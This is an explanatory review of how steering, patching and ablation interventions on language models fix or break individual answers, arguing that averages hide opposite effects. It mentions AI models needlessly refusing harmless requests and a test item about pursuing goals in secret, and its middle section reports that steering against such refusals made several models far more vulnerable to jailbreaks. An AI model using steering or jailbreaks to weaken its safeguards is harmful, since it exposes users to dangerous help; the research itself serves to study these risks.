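The most lopsided counts come from an intervention that doesn't change activations. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a small model solve mathematics problems with occasional help from a larger one. Both models predict each next token. When their predictions differ sharply, the larger model chooses that token, and the small model then continues. This disagreement is the detector, and it is meant to identify important decisions, not wrong final answers.

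The researchers paired Qwen3-0.6B-Base with the larger Qwen3-8B, which chose about 13% of the tokens. Over 400 problems, they counted 152 fixes and 3 breaks. The small model's baseline scores imply 212 errors and 188 right answers, so the pairing fixed about 72% of the errors and broke about 1.6% of the right answers.

Accuracy depended on which tokens the larger model chose. When it chose 4% of tokens at points of strong disagreement, average accuracy rose from 13.0% to 29.1%. When it chose 25% of tokens at random positions, accuracy reached only 26.4%. But the larger model supplied knowledge and reasoning that the small one may not have had, so the result doesn't show that the small model could have corrected itself.

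The count of three breaks also depends on a generous definition of success. Shen and colleagues let the model try each problem eight times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called Pass@8. A drop from eight correct attempts before the intervention to one afterwards would therefore not count as a break.

Their other results show such losses. When the larger model chose about 6% of the tokens for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of school mathematics problems solved at least once rose from 93% to 97%, but the share of correct attempts fell from 75.4% to 72.0%. On 50 graduate-level science questions, help with about 1% of the tokens raised Qwen3-0.6B-Base's Pass@8 from 78% to 82%, but its accuracy per attempt fell from 22.5% to 18.8%.

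## How often does steering push an example the wrong way?

Steering changes the scores on almost every example, but counts of fixes and breaks include only the changes large enough to alter the answer. Researchers who measured the scores directly found that steering directions that work on average can push about a third of examples away from the intended answer.

### Shifts in score and changes of answer

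Suppose that a question has two possible answers and a researcher steers towards one of them, the target. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measure the effect on a single example as a shift in the logit difference, which here is the target's logit minus the other answer's:

steering effect = logit difference with steering − logit difference in the baseline run

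An example is anti-steerable if its steering effect is negative. In this invented set of six questions, the target is always the right answer:

| Question | Baseline logit difference | With steering | Steering effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +1 | −3 | Stays right |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | Break |
| 3 | −2 | −5 | −3 | Stays wrong |
| 4 | −1 | +2 | +3 | Fix |
| 5 | −6 | −1 | +5 | Stays wrong |
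| 6 | +1 | +7 | +6 | Stays right |

The average steering effect is +1, but three of the six examples are anti-steerable. Of these, only question 2 breaks. On question 1, the right answer led by 4, so it stayed ahead after losing 3. On question 3, the model was already wrong and moved further from the right answer. Accuracy doesn't change because the one break cancels the one fix.

With two options, every example that breaks is anti-steerable, so the share of anti-steerable examples is an upper limit on the share of all examples that break. This limit doesn't hold with three or more options, because an example can break without being anti-steerable if the right answer gains on the wrong answer used in the formula but a third answer overtakes both.

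Steering an example the wrong way can matter even if the top answer stays the same. If the model samples its answers, its chance of answering question 1 correctly falls from 98% to 73%. But the count of anti-steerable examples doesn't measure how large the push is, since a loss of 0.01 counts the same as a loss of 3.

### Behaviours with almost as many wrong pushes as right ones

Tan, Chanin and colleagues were the first to study this variation example by example, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets. Most contain 1,000 questions that a language model wrote about a single trait. For example, one question asks whether the model would say it can pursue its goals better by working in secret.

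Most of these questions test attitudes and have no right answer. The target is the option that shows the trait, so switching to it is equivalent to a fix, and switching away from it is equivalent to a break.

The researchers tested each question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the logit differences. They call the line's slope steerability, and an example with a negative slope is anti-steerable. Braun and colleagues' definition uses only one strength, usually 1, so the two definitions can disagree. If negative strengths lower an example's score as intended but positive ones barely change it, the slope is positive, even if the score at strength 1 is slightly below the baseline.

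Every behaviour had some anti-steerable examples, and in several datasets they made up almost half. A direction unrelated to the behaviour would push roughly half of the examples each way, so in these datasets the steering direction gave little or no consistent control. The researchers searched again for the best layer on the worst datasets and almost always found the one they had already used, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the result.

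### Steering towards a letter instead of a trait

Part of the variation came from how the questions presented the options. Suppose that a direction adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the trait, but also adds 2 in favour of whichever option has the label "A". The effect then depends on the label of the target:

effect when the target is A = 1 + 2 = +3

effect when the target is B = 1 − 2 = −1

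If each label marks the target in half of the examples, the average effect is +1, but half of the examples are anti-steerable, meaning that steering pushes them the wrong way. The effects also form two clusters, a pattern that was more common among the less steerable datasets.

Tan and colleagues found this kind of bias towards "A" or "B", and towards "Yes" or "No" in the datasets that used those answers. The bias explained much of the variation between examples in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. The preferred label differed between datasets, although models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No".

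The researchers had already balanced the labels in the examples they used to build each direction, so balancing doesn't prevent the bias. Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for one letter wouldn't remove it either, because that preference affects the baseline score, while this bias affects how far steering moves the score.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other. The rank correlation between the two models' steerability scores was 0.77 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. They also added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Directions built without those instructions usually still worked, but less well on average. The more the instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour, the worse the directions tended to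 transfer, though this relationship was weak. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

### Seven ways to build the direction

Poor training examples might produce unreliable directions. To test this, Braun and colleagues built directions for 36 datasets of the same kind, using seven types of prompt. The prompts included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, five worked examples, or a combination of these. For each behaviour and prompt type, they built the direction from 250 examples and tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 500 others.

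All seven prompt types shifted the logit difference towards the target on average. Someone who looked only at this average would conclude that every recipe works. But depending on the prompt type, between 29% and 43% of examples moved the wrong way:

| Datasets | Average steering effect | Anti-steerable examples |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | +2.12 to +3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | Positive for all seven prompt types | 29% to 43% |
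| Six least steerable | Negative for some prompt types | About half |

The ranges in the table are for the seven prompt types. For individual datasets, the share of anti-steerable examples ran from 3% to 50%. These figures don't show how many answers switched away from the target. That number could be far lower.

No prompt type was clearly best, although different prompt types often produced different directions for the same behaviour. The cosine similarity between these directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

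*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, also compares the effects on individual examples. For most prompt types, the same datasets were easy to steer, but the easy examples overlapped much less. Effects from the prompts with five worked examples were even negatively correlated with those from many other types. An example that one direction pushes the wrong way may therefore respond well to another direction for the same behaviour.

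### Predicting which behaviours will be unreliable

A steering direction is the average of the differences between pairs of activations, and it may or may not be similar to the individual differences. In an invented example, there are two pairs, and each activation has two numbers. If the differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and the similarity is only 0.32. The large second components cancel out, which leaves a short vector that resembles neither difference.

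Braun calculated this similarity for all 36 datasets. Steering had a larger mean effect and fewer anti-steerable examples in datasets where the differences were more closely aligned with their average. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all differences within a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

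The other predictor is how well the steering direction separates activations with the target answer from activations with the other answer. Braun projected both groups onto the line through their averages and calculated:

d′ = distance between the two averages / typical spread within a group

The typical spread is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. If the averages are 2 apart and the spread is 0.5, d′ is 4. For bell-shaped groups of equal spread, a cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify about 2% of activations. If the averages are still 2 apart but the spread is 2, d′ is 1 and the cut-off would misclassify about 31%. A higher d′ was also associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable examples.

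Both relationships were statistically significant, and a researcher can calculate either measure before steering. The measures help identify unreliable behaviours, but they don't identify which examples within a dataset steering will push the wrong way.

Braun acknowledges that a correlation doesn't show that poor agreement causes unreliable steering. In his comparison of prompt types, adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree more closely but didn't make steering clearly more reliable. This may be because every pair then shares the same contrast between two instructions, which would raise agreement even if that contrast doesn't capture the behaviour. The test questions also used a fixed format, which may have favoured directions built from similar prompts.

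Braun also looked for other directions that might separate the groups better. Linear classifiers separated the groups almost completely, even in datasets where the groups overlapped along the steering direction. But he tested the classifiers on the same activations he had trained them on, so this doesn't show that a better steering direction exists. With only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, a linear classifier can nearly always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

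### Harm to other inputs

Steering can also work on the inputs it targets but do harm on others, which the medical triage study did not measure. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests, for example, sometimes also refuse harmless ones, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to reduce these needless refusals in four models, then checked whether the models still refused dangerous requests.

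As a precaution, the researchers included proper refusals in the training examples so that the direction would preserve them. They also chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones.

They then tested harmful requests in plain form and with added text designed to get around a model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. A separate model judged whether the responses were safe. With the difference-of-means method, the rates before and after steering were:

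| Model | Complied with harmless requests that sound harmful | Safe responses to plain harmful requests | Safe responses to harmful requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering would have looked successful in every model if judged by the target measure alone. Adding plain harmful requests would have changed little, since most of the rates for those requests moved by only a few points. But with jailbreaks, the rate of safe responses fell in all 20 combinations of model and method.

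Goyal and Daumé report that steering lowers Llama-3.1-8B's rate of safe responses by 35% to 55%, depending on the method. These percentages are relative to the baseline rate, and the absolute drop is 19 to 30 percentage points. The relative drop is useful because it is also the lowest possible break rate, where a break is a safe response that becomes unsafe. When the rate of safe responses falls from 55% to 27%, at least 28 of every 55 safe responses (51%) must have become unsafe. If steering also made some unsafe responses safe, the break rate was higher.

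The researchers suggest an explanation based on a two-dimensional plot of Qwen's activations, where harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A direction that makes the model comply with harmless requests may therefore also affect harmful requests with jailbreaks. The plot keeps only two dimensions of the activations, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

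Goyal and Daumé got a similar result when they steered models to follow information in the prompt that contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models followed the prompt more often and could still answer questions from memory when it contained no information, but irrelevant text also misled them more easily. An evaluation of the target behaviour alone would have missed this, because it would have counted following the prompt as a success.

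Steering for other purposes can also weaken safeguards. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering in certain directions raised the jailbreak success rate by up to 57%.

### Harm to other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects across a wider range of behaviours. They tried to change harmful responses, hallucinations (made-up or contradictory statements) or social bias in three models, using five methods. For each target, they also measured behaviours they weren't targeting, including flattery, reasoning, moral judgment and political views. They called the benchmark SteeringControl in an earlier version of the study.

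They summarise the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − baseline score)²)

The average covers all datasets outside the target. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out across datasets. If four scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, their average change is zero, but entanglement is about 7. But each score is itself an average over many examples, so equal numbers of fixes and breaks within one dataset would add nothing to entanglement.

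Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in all cases. The largest changes were in moral and political judgments and in social behaviours, such as flattery and attempts to prolong a conversation. For these, entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5% in the other two models. Checking for side effects with reasoning tests alone would have missed almost all of them.

Two of the methods substantially reduced how often Llama contradicted the text in its prompt, and they would have looked successful if only hallucination had been tested. But steering for this target could also make Llama more willing to help with harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgments. This happened even with a variant that steers only when the activations meet a condition. In the earlier version of the study, that variant had often reduced side effects while barely weakening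 the effect on the target behavior.

Siu and colleagues also divided each method's effectiveness on its target by its entanglement, which is its score for side effects. For hallucination, this ratio was above 1 in only 2 of 15 combinations of model and method, so the side effects usually scored higher than the intended effect. In four combinations, all with Gemma-2-2B, the ratio was negative because steering made hallucination worse on average.

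The same method could also help one model and backfire in another. Contrastive Activation Addition, the method that both Tan and Braun studied, had a ratio of 4.14 for reducing bias in Llama, but −0.41 in Gemma and −0.05 in Qwen. This is consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that models agree on which behaviours are easy to steer, because two models can rank 40 behaviours in a similar order even if steering a particular behaviour helps in one model and backfires in the other.

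The 2026 conference version of *SteeringSafety* reports losses of up to 76% on social behaviours. Steering against hallucination also shifted the political leaning of the answers, by between 21% to the right and 19% to the left, depending on the model. Some of this shift may not reflect a change in political leaning. The earlier version excluded Llama's political scores because the model's answers often matched neither option, so the scores partly measured how the answers were worded.

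## Why can patching or ablating a component have the opposite effect?

Ablating a component that seems to support the right answer sometimes raises that answer's score, and patching in an activation from a successful run sometimes makes the output worse. The component may favour the right answer on some prompts and the wrong one on others, or it may lower the right answer's score even in the intact model. Later components may also behave differently when it is ablated, and a patched activation may be incompatible with the other activations in the run that receives it. The average effect isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

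### One patch, opposite effects

If a user asks for the capital of France but forbids the word "Paris", a model may answer "Paris" anyway. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied such failures in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana collected 2,500 questions with one-word answers and gave the model each one with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. With greedy decoding, the model obeyed the ban on 1,876 questions and gave the forbidden word on 624.

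Rana then patched 125 questions from each group. The model processed the question with the ban, and Rana overwrote the residual stream after one layer with its value from the run without the ban. The patch covered only the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses the first word of its answer. The table shows how much the patch changed the forbidden word's probability. The last two columns combine Rana's figures for the two groups, first with equal weights and then in the proportions of the full set:

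| Patched layer | Model had obeyed | Model had failed | Average, equal groups | Average, full-set mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Less than 0.01 either way | Less than 0.01 either way | About 0 | About 0 |
| 24–25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 | About −0.05 | About 0 |
| 26 | +0.24 | −0.11 to −0.14 | About +0.06 | About +0.15 |
| 27 | +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 | About +0.13 | About +0.25 |

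When the model had obeyed the ban, the late layers contained the ban's effect, so the patch removed that effect and made the forbidden word more likely. When the model had failed to obey, the patch made the word less likely. Rana suggests that naming the forbidden word had made the model more likely to use it, and that the patch undid this.

Averaged over the full set's mix of successes and failures, patching layers 24–25 would seem to do almost nothing, although it lowers the forbidden word's probability by about 0.15 where the model failed. Patching layer 27 would seem simply to make the word more likely.

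The layer 27 result is weaker evidence about the mechanism than its size suggests. No layers follow layer 27, so patching it replaces the model's output with the one it gave without the ban. The figures therefore measure how the ban changed the output, not where in the network the change happened. The effects at layers 20 to 25 are better evidence of where it happened. The difference in sign also comes partly from how Rana formed the groups. When the model obeys, the forbidden word usually has a low probability already, so that probability can hardly fall further.

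The effect on failures also depends on the mix of questions. Rana drew 50 questions from each of five ranges, based on the forbidden word's probability without the ban. The highest range, 0.8 and above, contains 70% of all failures but only about a fifth of the patched ones. Within that range, the ban lowered the word's average probability from 0.94 to 0.86 even where the model failed, so a last-layer patch would raise it again. The negative average must come from questions where the forbidden word was less likely.

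Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in a first version of the study, in which patches had reused activations altered by earlier patches.

### Components that work against the answer

Ablating a component can also help because the component was lowering the right answer's logit. The best-known examples come from a 2022 study in which Kevin Wang and colleagues examined how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave a coat to". The right answer is "Anna", the indirect object. Attention heads called name movers copy this name to the end of the sentence and raise its logit, while two negative name movers lower it. Later research found that one of the two suppresses whichever token the model currently favours, so ablating it raises that token's logit.

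A higher logit for the right answer doesn't necessarily mean more right answers. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 prompts, and ablating an attention head adds 1 to the logit lead of whichever name is ahead. The mean logit difference in favour of the right name rises by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, because the right name gains 1 on 80 prompts and loses 1 on the other 20. But no answer changes, because the name that was ahead on each prompt is now further ahead.

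In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found single neurons with a similar role in larger models. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and the researchers paired each statement with one that had the opposite truth value because a single fact was changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, they replaced one late neuron's activation with its value from the paired statement, which would normally move the model towards the wrong verdict. Instead, the patch increased the right verdict's lead, summed over the true and false statements in a pair, by 5.7 logits from an average of 18.8. The researchers used only pairs that the model already judged correctly, so the larger lead couldn't fix any answers.

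### Self-repair

Sometimes a component supports the answer, but ablating it does less damage than expected because later components change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated the layer and measured how far that logit fell.

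For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The fall should have been at least that large, because later layers that rely on the missing output may also do worse. But when the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more, and late MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit, lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

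Self-repair occurs in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, so it doesn't require dropout. Dropout had been proposed as a cause because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which might teach the rest to compensate.

Restoring 70% of a loss makes an ablation look weaker but doesn't reverse its effect. For that, later components have to restore more than the ablation removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this happens on individual tokens. Their measure is:

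self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose that an attention head has a direct effect of +0.5 and that ablation reduces it to zero, a change of −0.5. The possible results include:

| Change in the correct token's logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
| −0.2 | +0.3 | Partial repair |
| +0.1 | +0.6 | Overcorrection, so the ablation helps |
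| −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |

In downstream breakage, later components do worse without the head, so removing it does more damage than the loss of its direct effect alone. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a separate category and don't study it further. Averaging over tokens can hide the difference between breakage and self-repair. If self-repair is +0.6 on one token and −0.3 on another, the average is +0.15, which looks like weak repair even though the first token shows much more repair and the second shows breakage.

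The researchers ablated individual heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. Many heads in later layers showed partial repair on average. But when they plotted 5,000 tokens for single heads in Pythia-410M, the amount of repair varied widely. Some tokens showed little repair, and on others the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

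Some of this comes from a rescaling step called LayerNorm. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head often makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If the ablated head is in the last layer and nothing else responds, the change in the correct token's logit is:

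change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.2 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.2, or about +0.1. Ablating the head therefore raises the correct token's logit, even though the head had supported that token.

Rushing and Nanda found that, for one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, rescaling offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by about the same factor, so by itself it hardly ever changes which token has the highest logit. A study that measures only the correct token's logit can therefore record an improvement even when the intervention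 hasn't corrected a wrong prediction.

### Repair, or less opposition?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent self-repair comes from components that already opposed the answer in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By Rushing and Nanda's measure, the self-repair is 0.7, even though no other component has taken over the head's role.

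Rushing and Nanda had already described this pattern, which they call anti-erasure. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to self-repair usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. But they doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, whereas Ahmad and colleagues think anti-erasure is enough to explain it.

Removing only part of a signal helps test this. A backup that switches on when a signal is lost should do nothing until the loss reaches some level, while an opposing component should respond in proportion to the loss. To compare the two, Ahmad and colleagues needed to measure how much of the signal an intervention removes, which they call the dose.

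Take a neuron that helps a model tell true statements from false ones. Let m be the midpoint between its activations on a statement and on the matching statement, and let Δ be its activation on the matching statement minus its activation on the current one. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives a dose of:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the matching statement. If the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the doses are:

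| Activation set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Setting this neuron to zero moves it past its value for the false statement when the input is the true one, and doubles its signal when the input is the false one. The ablation therefore doesn't remove the signal, and it would tend to harm the right answer on the true statement and support it on the false one.

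Mean ablation gives an average dose of zero if the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements. But the dose for an individual pair can be far from zero, and in this study it reached a magnitude of 5.1.

In each of the four models tested, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the right verdict's lead. The researchers varied the dose on these neurons and measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. They then fitted a line:

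contribution = constant + γλ

When γ is negative, the component's contribution rises as the signal weakens. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, γ is −0.73 and the constant for true statements is −0.33, so its contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 with the signal removed and +0.40 with the signal reversed. A researcher who ablated the signal might mistake the rise from −1.06 to −0.33 for a repair, but the neuron still pushes the model away from the right verdict, only less strongly.

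Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers fitted the lines using doses of 1, 0 and −1. At the held-out doses of ½ and −½, the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

They also tested the name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small. A line fitted seven of the ten later heads, and all seven slopes were negative. The negative name mover that suppresses the leading token had by far the steepest slope.

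This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, but it doesn't settle what causes self-repair in general. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, and a curve predicted the results there better than the line did. The researchers also chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so the count doesn't show how common opposing components are in a whole model.

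A component can have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the intact model. For example, a backup component would have a negative slope if it contributed nothing in the intact model and gradually more as the signal faded. The Gemma neuron clearly did oppose the answer, because its contribution was already negative before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other components may become active only after an ablation.

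They found that LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, far less than the roughly 30% Rushing and Nanda found. The two results are compatible because removing a head usually shortens the final vector, while replacing a neuron's value with one from another statement doesn't necessarily do so.

### Activations that don't fit the run

A patch can fail even when the activation comes from a run in which the model answered correctly. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model always chose 9.11 when the prompt began with "Q:" and ended with "A:", but always chose 9.8 when the prompt had no "Q:" and ended with "Answer:".

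Sandoval first copied the whole output of a late layer from the successful run into the failing one. The model repeated fragments of slashes and "php" instead of producing either answer. He then copied only the attention output of layer 10 and let that layer's MLP process it as usual, and the model answered correctly. The same patch at layer 9 or 11 didn't work.

Sandoval concludes that the two prompt formats create incompatible activations, but a simpler misalignment probably contributed. The opening "Q:" shifts every later word to a later position, and he matched activations by position, up to the length of the shorter prompt. Many words would therefore have received activations computed for a different word.

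The successful patch gave the right answer in all 1,000 runs, but with greedy decoding these were one test repeated 1,000 times. Sandoval tried four other pairs of numbers. The model made the same mistake on one of them, 10.9 and 10.11, and the patch didn't correct it. The model already answered the other three correctly, and Sandoval marked the patch as not applicable to them. The patch therefore fixed one of the two errors. Sandoval also copied the attention output in the other direction, which made the model give the wrong answer on the prompt it normally gets right. This shows that layer 10 can cause the error, but the study didn't test whether the corrective patch breaks right answers.

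Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, which studies a model that makes predictions from tables of numbers rather than text. In one task, the model had to predict the square of the sum of 50 numbers. The researchers shifted ten of the numbers to corrupt the input, then restored the output of one attention head at a time from the clean run. Restoring one head at layer 17 gave a recovery of −25.5%, and restoring another at layer 13 gave −18.5%, so both patches moved the prediction further from the clean one. The researchers suggest that by these layers the two runs had diverged too far for a clean activation to fit into the corrupted run.

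On a simpler task, they replaced everything a layer passes on and recovered about 100% of the clean prediction at every layer. This was guaranteed because the remaining layers received the same input as in the clean run. Sandoval's whole-layer patches didn't guarantee full recovery because his two prompts differed in length.

Negative recovery can also come from restoring a head that normally opposes the answer, such as a negative name mover, so it doesn't prove a mismatch. A researcher could tell the two cases apart by ablating the head in the clean run, where there is no second input to cause a mismatch. If the clean answer's score rises, the head was probably opposing it.

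### Testing only right answers or only errors

Researchers who study a mechanism often keep only the examples that the model answers correctly. Liang and Pan (2026) did this in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* with a small transformer trained to work through problems in hidden vectors instead of written steps. Each problem is a list of numbers. The model multiplies a running result by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For 3, 4 and 5, the running result goes from 3 to 13 and then to 16.

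In one experiment, the researchers stopped the position that produces the answer from reading the positions that hold the hidden steps. Accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%. It started at 100% because they had removed every problem the model got wrong, so there were no wrong answers for the intervention to fix.

The researchers also tested patching on problems that the model solved. They changed one input number so that the answer became wrong, then restored activations from the original run. Restoring the right activation brought accuracy back to 100%. This corrected errors that the researchers had introduced. Selecting solved problems makes sense for studying how the model reaches right answers, but we can't tell from the results what the same interventions would do to the model's own mistakes.

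As noted earlier, a test set of right answers can reveal only breaks, and a test set of errors only fixes. Suppose that an ablation breaks 40 of 800 right answers and fixes 30 of 200 wrong ones:

| Examples tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | What the component seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 100% | 95% | Support right answers |
| Errors only | 0% | 15% | Cause errors |
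| All examples | 80% | 79% | Very little |

All three rows describe the same ablation, but each row alone would lead a reader to a different conclusion about the component.

Looking only at a model's errors can also make an ordinary feature of the model look like their cause. The attention heads in Rana's model gave more weight to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of the cases where the model used the word, and in 93% of the cases where it avoided it. Without this comparison, which was missing from the first version of the study, the extra weight would seem to explain why the ban failed.

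## What do unequal fixes and breaks reveal about redundant or distributed mechanisms?

Restoring a component sometimes fixes many answers even though removing it breaks few, or the reverse. For the simplest toy mechanisms, this imbalance indicates whether the mechanism is redundant (any of several components is enough to produce the behaviour) or distributed (many components each contribute part of it). In real models, however, differences in margin, strength or method can produce the same counts.

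### Either, both or a sum

Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third. In the clean run both carry the right signal, and in the corrupted run neither does. If either signal is enough (an OR circuit), removing A from the clean run doesn't break the answer, because B still works. Restoring A in the corrupted run fixes the answer. If the model needs both signals (an AND circuit), removing A breaks the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't fix it.

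| Mechanism | Remove A from the clean run | Remove A and B | Restore A in the corrupted run | Restore A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No break | Break | Fix | Fix |
| The model needs both | Break | Break | No fix | Fix |
| Only A matters | Break | Break | Fix | Fix |
| Neither matters | No break | No break | No fix | No fix |
| Many components add up | Depends on the margin | Depends on the margin | Depends on the margin | Depends on the margin |

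*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) works out which direction of patching can find each kind of circuit. Noising (patching into the clean run) finds every part of an AND circuit but not of an OR circuit, and denoising (patching into the corrupted run) does the reverse. Both find every part of a sum.

For a sum, this holds only if the researcher measures small changes in score. Counts of fixes and breaks can miss them. Suppose that ten components each add 1 to the right answer's lead over its rival, and the rest of the network subtracts a fixed amount:

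| Subtracted by the rest | Lead with all ten | Lead after removing one | Lead after restoring only one | Apparent mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 (no break) | 0.5 (fix) | Any one is enough |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 (no break) | −4.5 (no fix) | The component doesn't matter |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 (break) | −8.5 (no fix) | The model needs all ten |

The ten components work identically in all three rows, and only the margin differs. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that pass/fail measures can make one of many contributors look either irrelevant or solely responsible.

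The order of the components also matters. In another of their toy examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron fixes the answer, because its clean value already reflects the head's output, while restoring only the head does not. If restoring a late component fixes the answer, that is therefore poor evidence about how many earlier components the model needed.

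Scores can separate mechanisms that answers confuse, provided the researcher removes components both separately and together. Suppose that A and B between them produce a lead of 6:

| Mechanism | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| The model needs both | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| A sum | −3 | −3 | −6 |

Disabling two components together has a larger effect than the two separate effects combined if either component is enough, a smaller effect if the model needs both, and an equal effect if their contributions add. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that tests of one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes, so researchers may have to search over sets of components. The number of possible tests grows quickly, since five components form 31 possible sets and fifteen form 32,767.

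*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in language models from three families. Zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Even an exhaustive search can therefore give different results depending on what replaces the missing activations.

### Errors and right answers are different questions

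In the toy circuits, the working run and the failing run form a matched pair. Natural errors and natural successes don't. Fixes come from questions the model got wrong and breaks from questions it got right, and the two groups may differ in difficulty, in subject and in how far the chosen answer leads. Here is an invented result for questions with two options:

| Lead of the chosen answer | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
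|---|---|---|
| Under 5 logits | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 |
| 5 logits or more | 5 of 50 | 9 of 90 |
| All | 50 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

Overall, the fix rate is almost three times the break rate. But among answers with similar leads the two rates are equal, at 90% each when the lead is small and 10% each when it is large. The intervention acts in the same way on right and wrong answers, and the overall fix rate is higher because the model was less sure of its errors.

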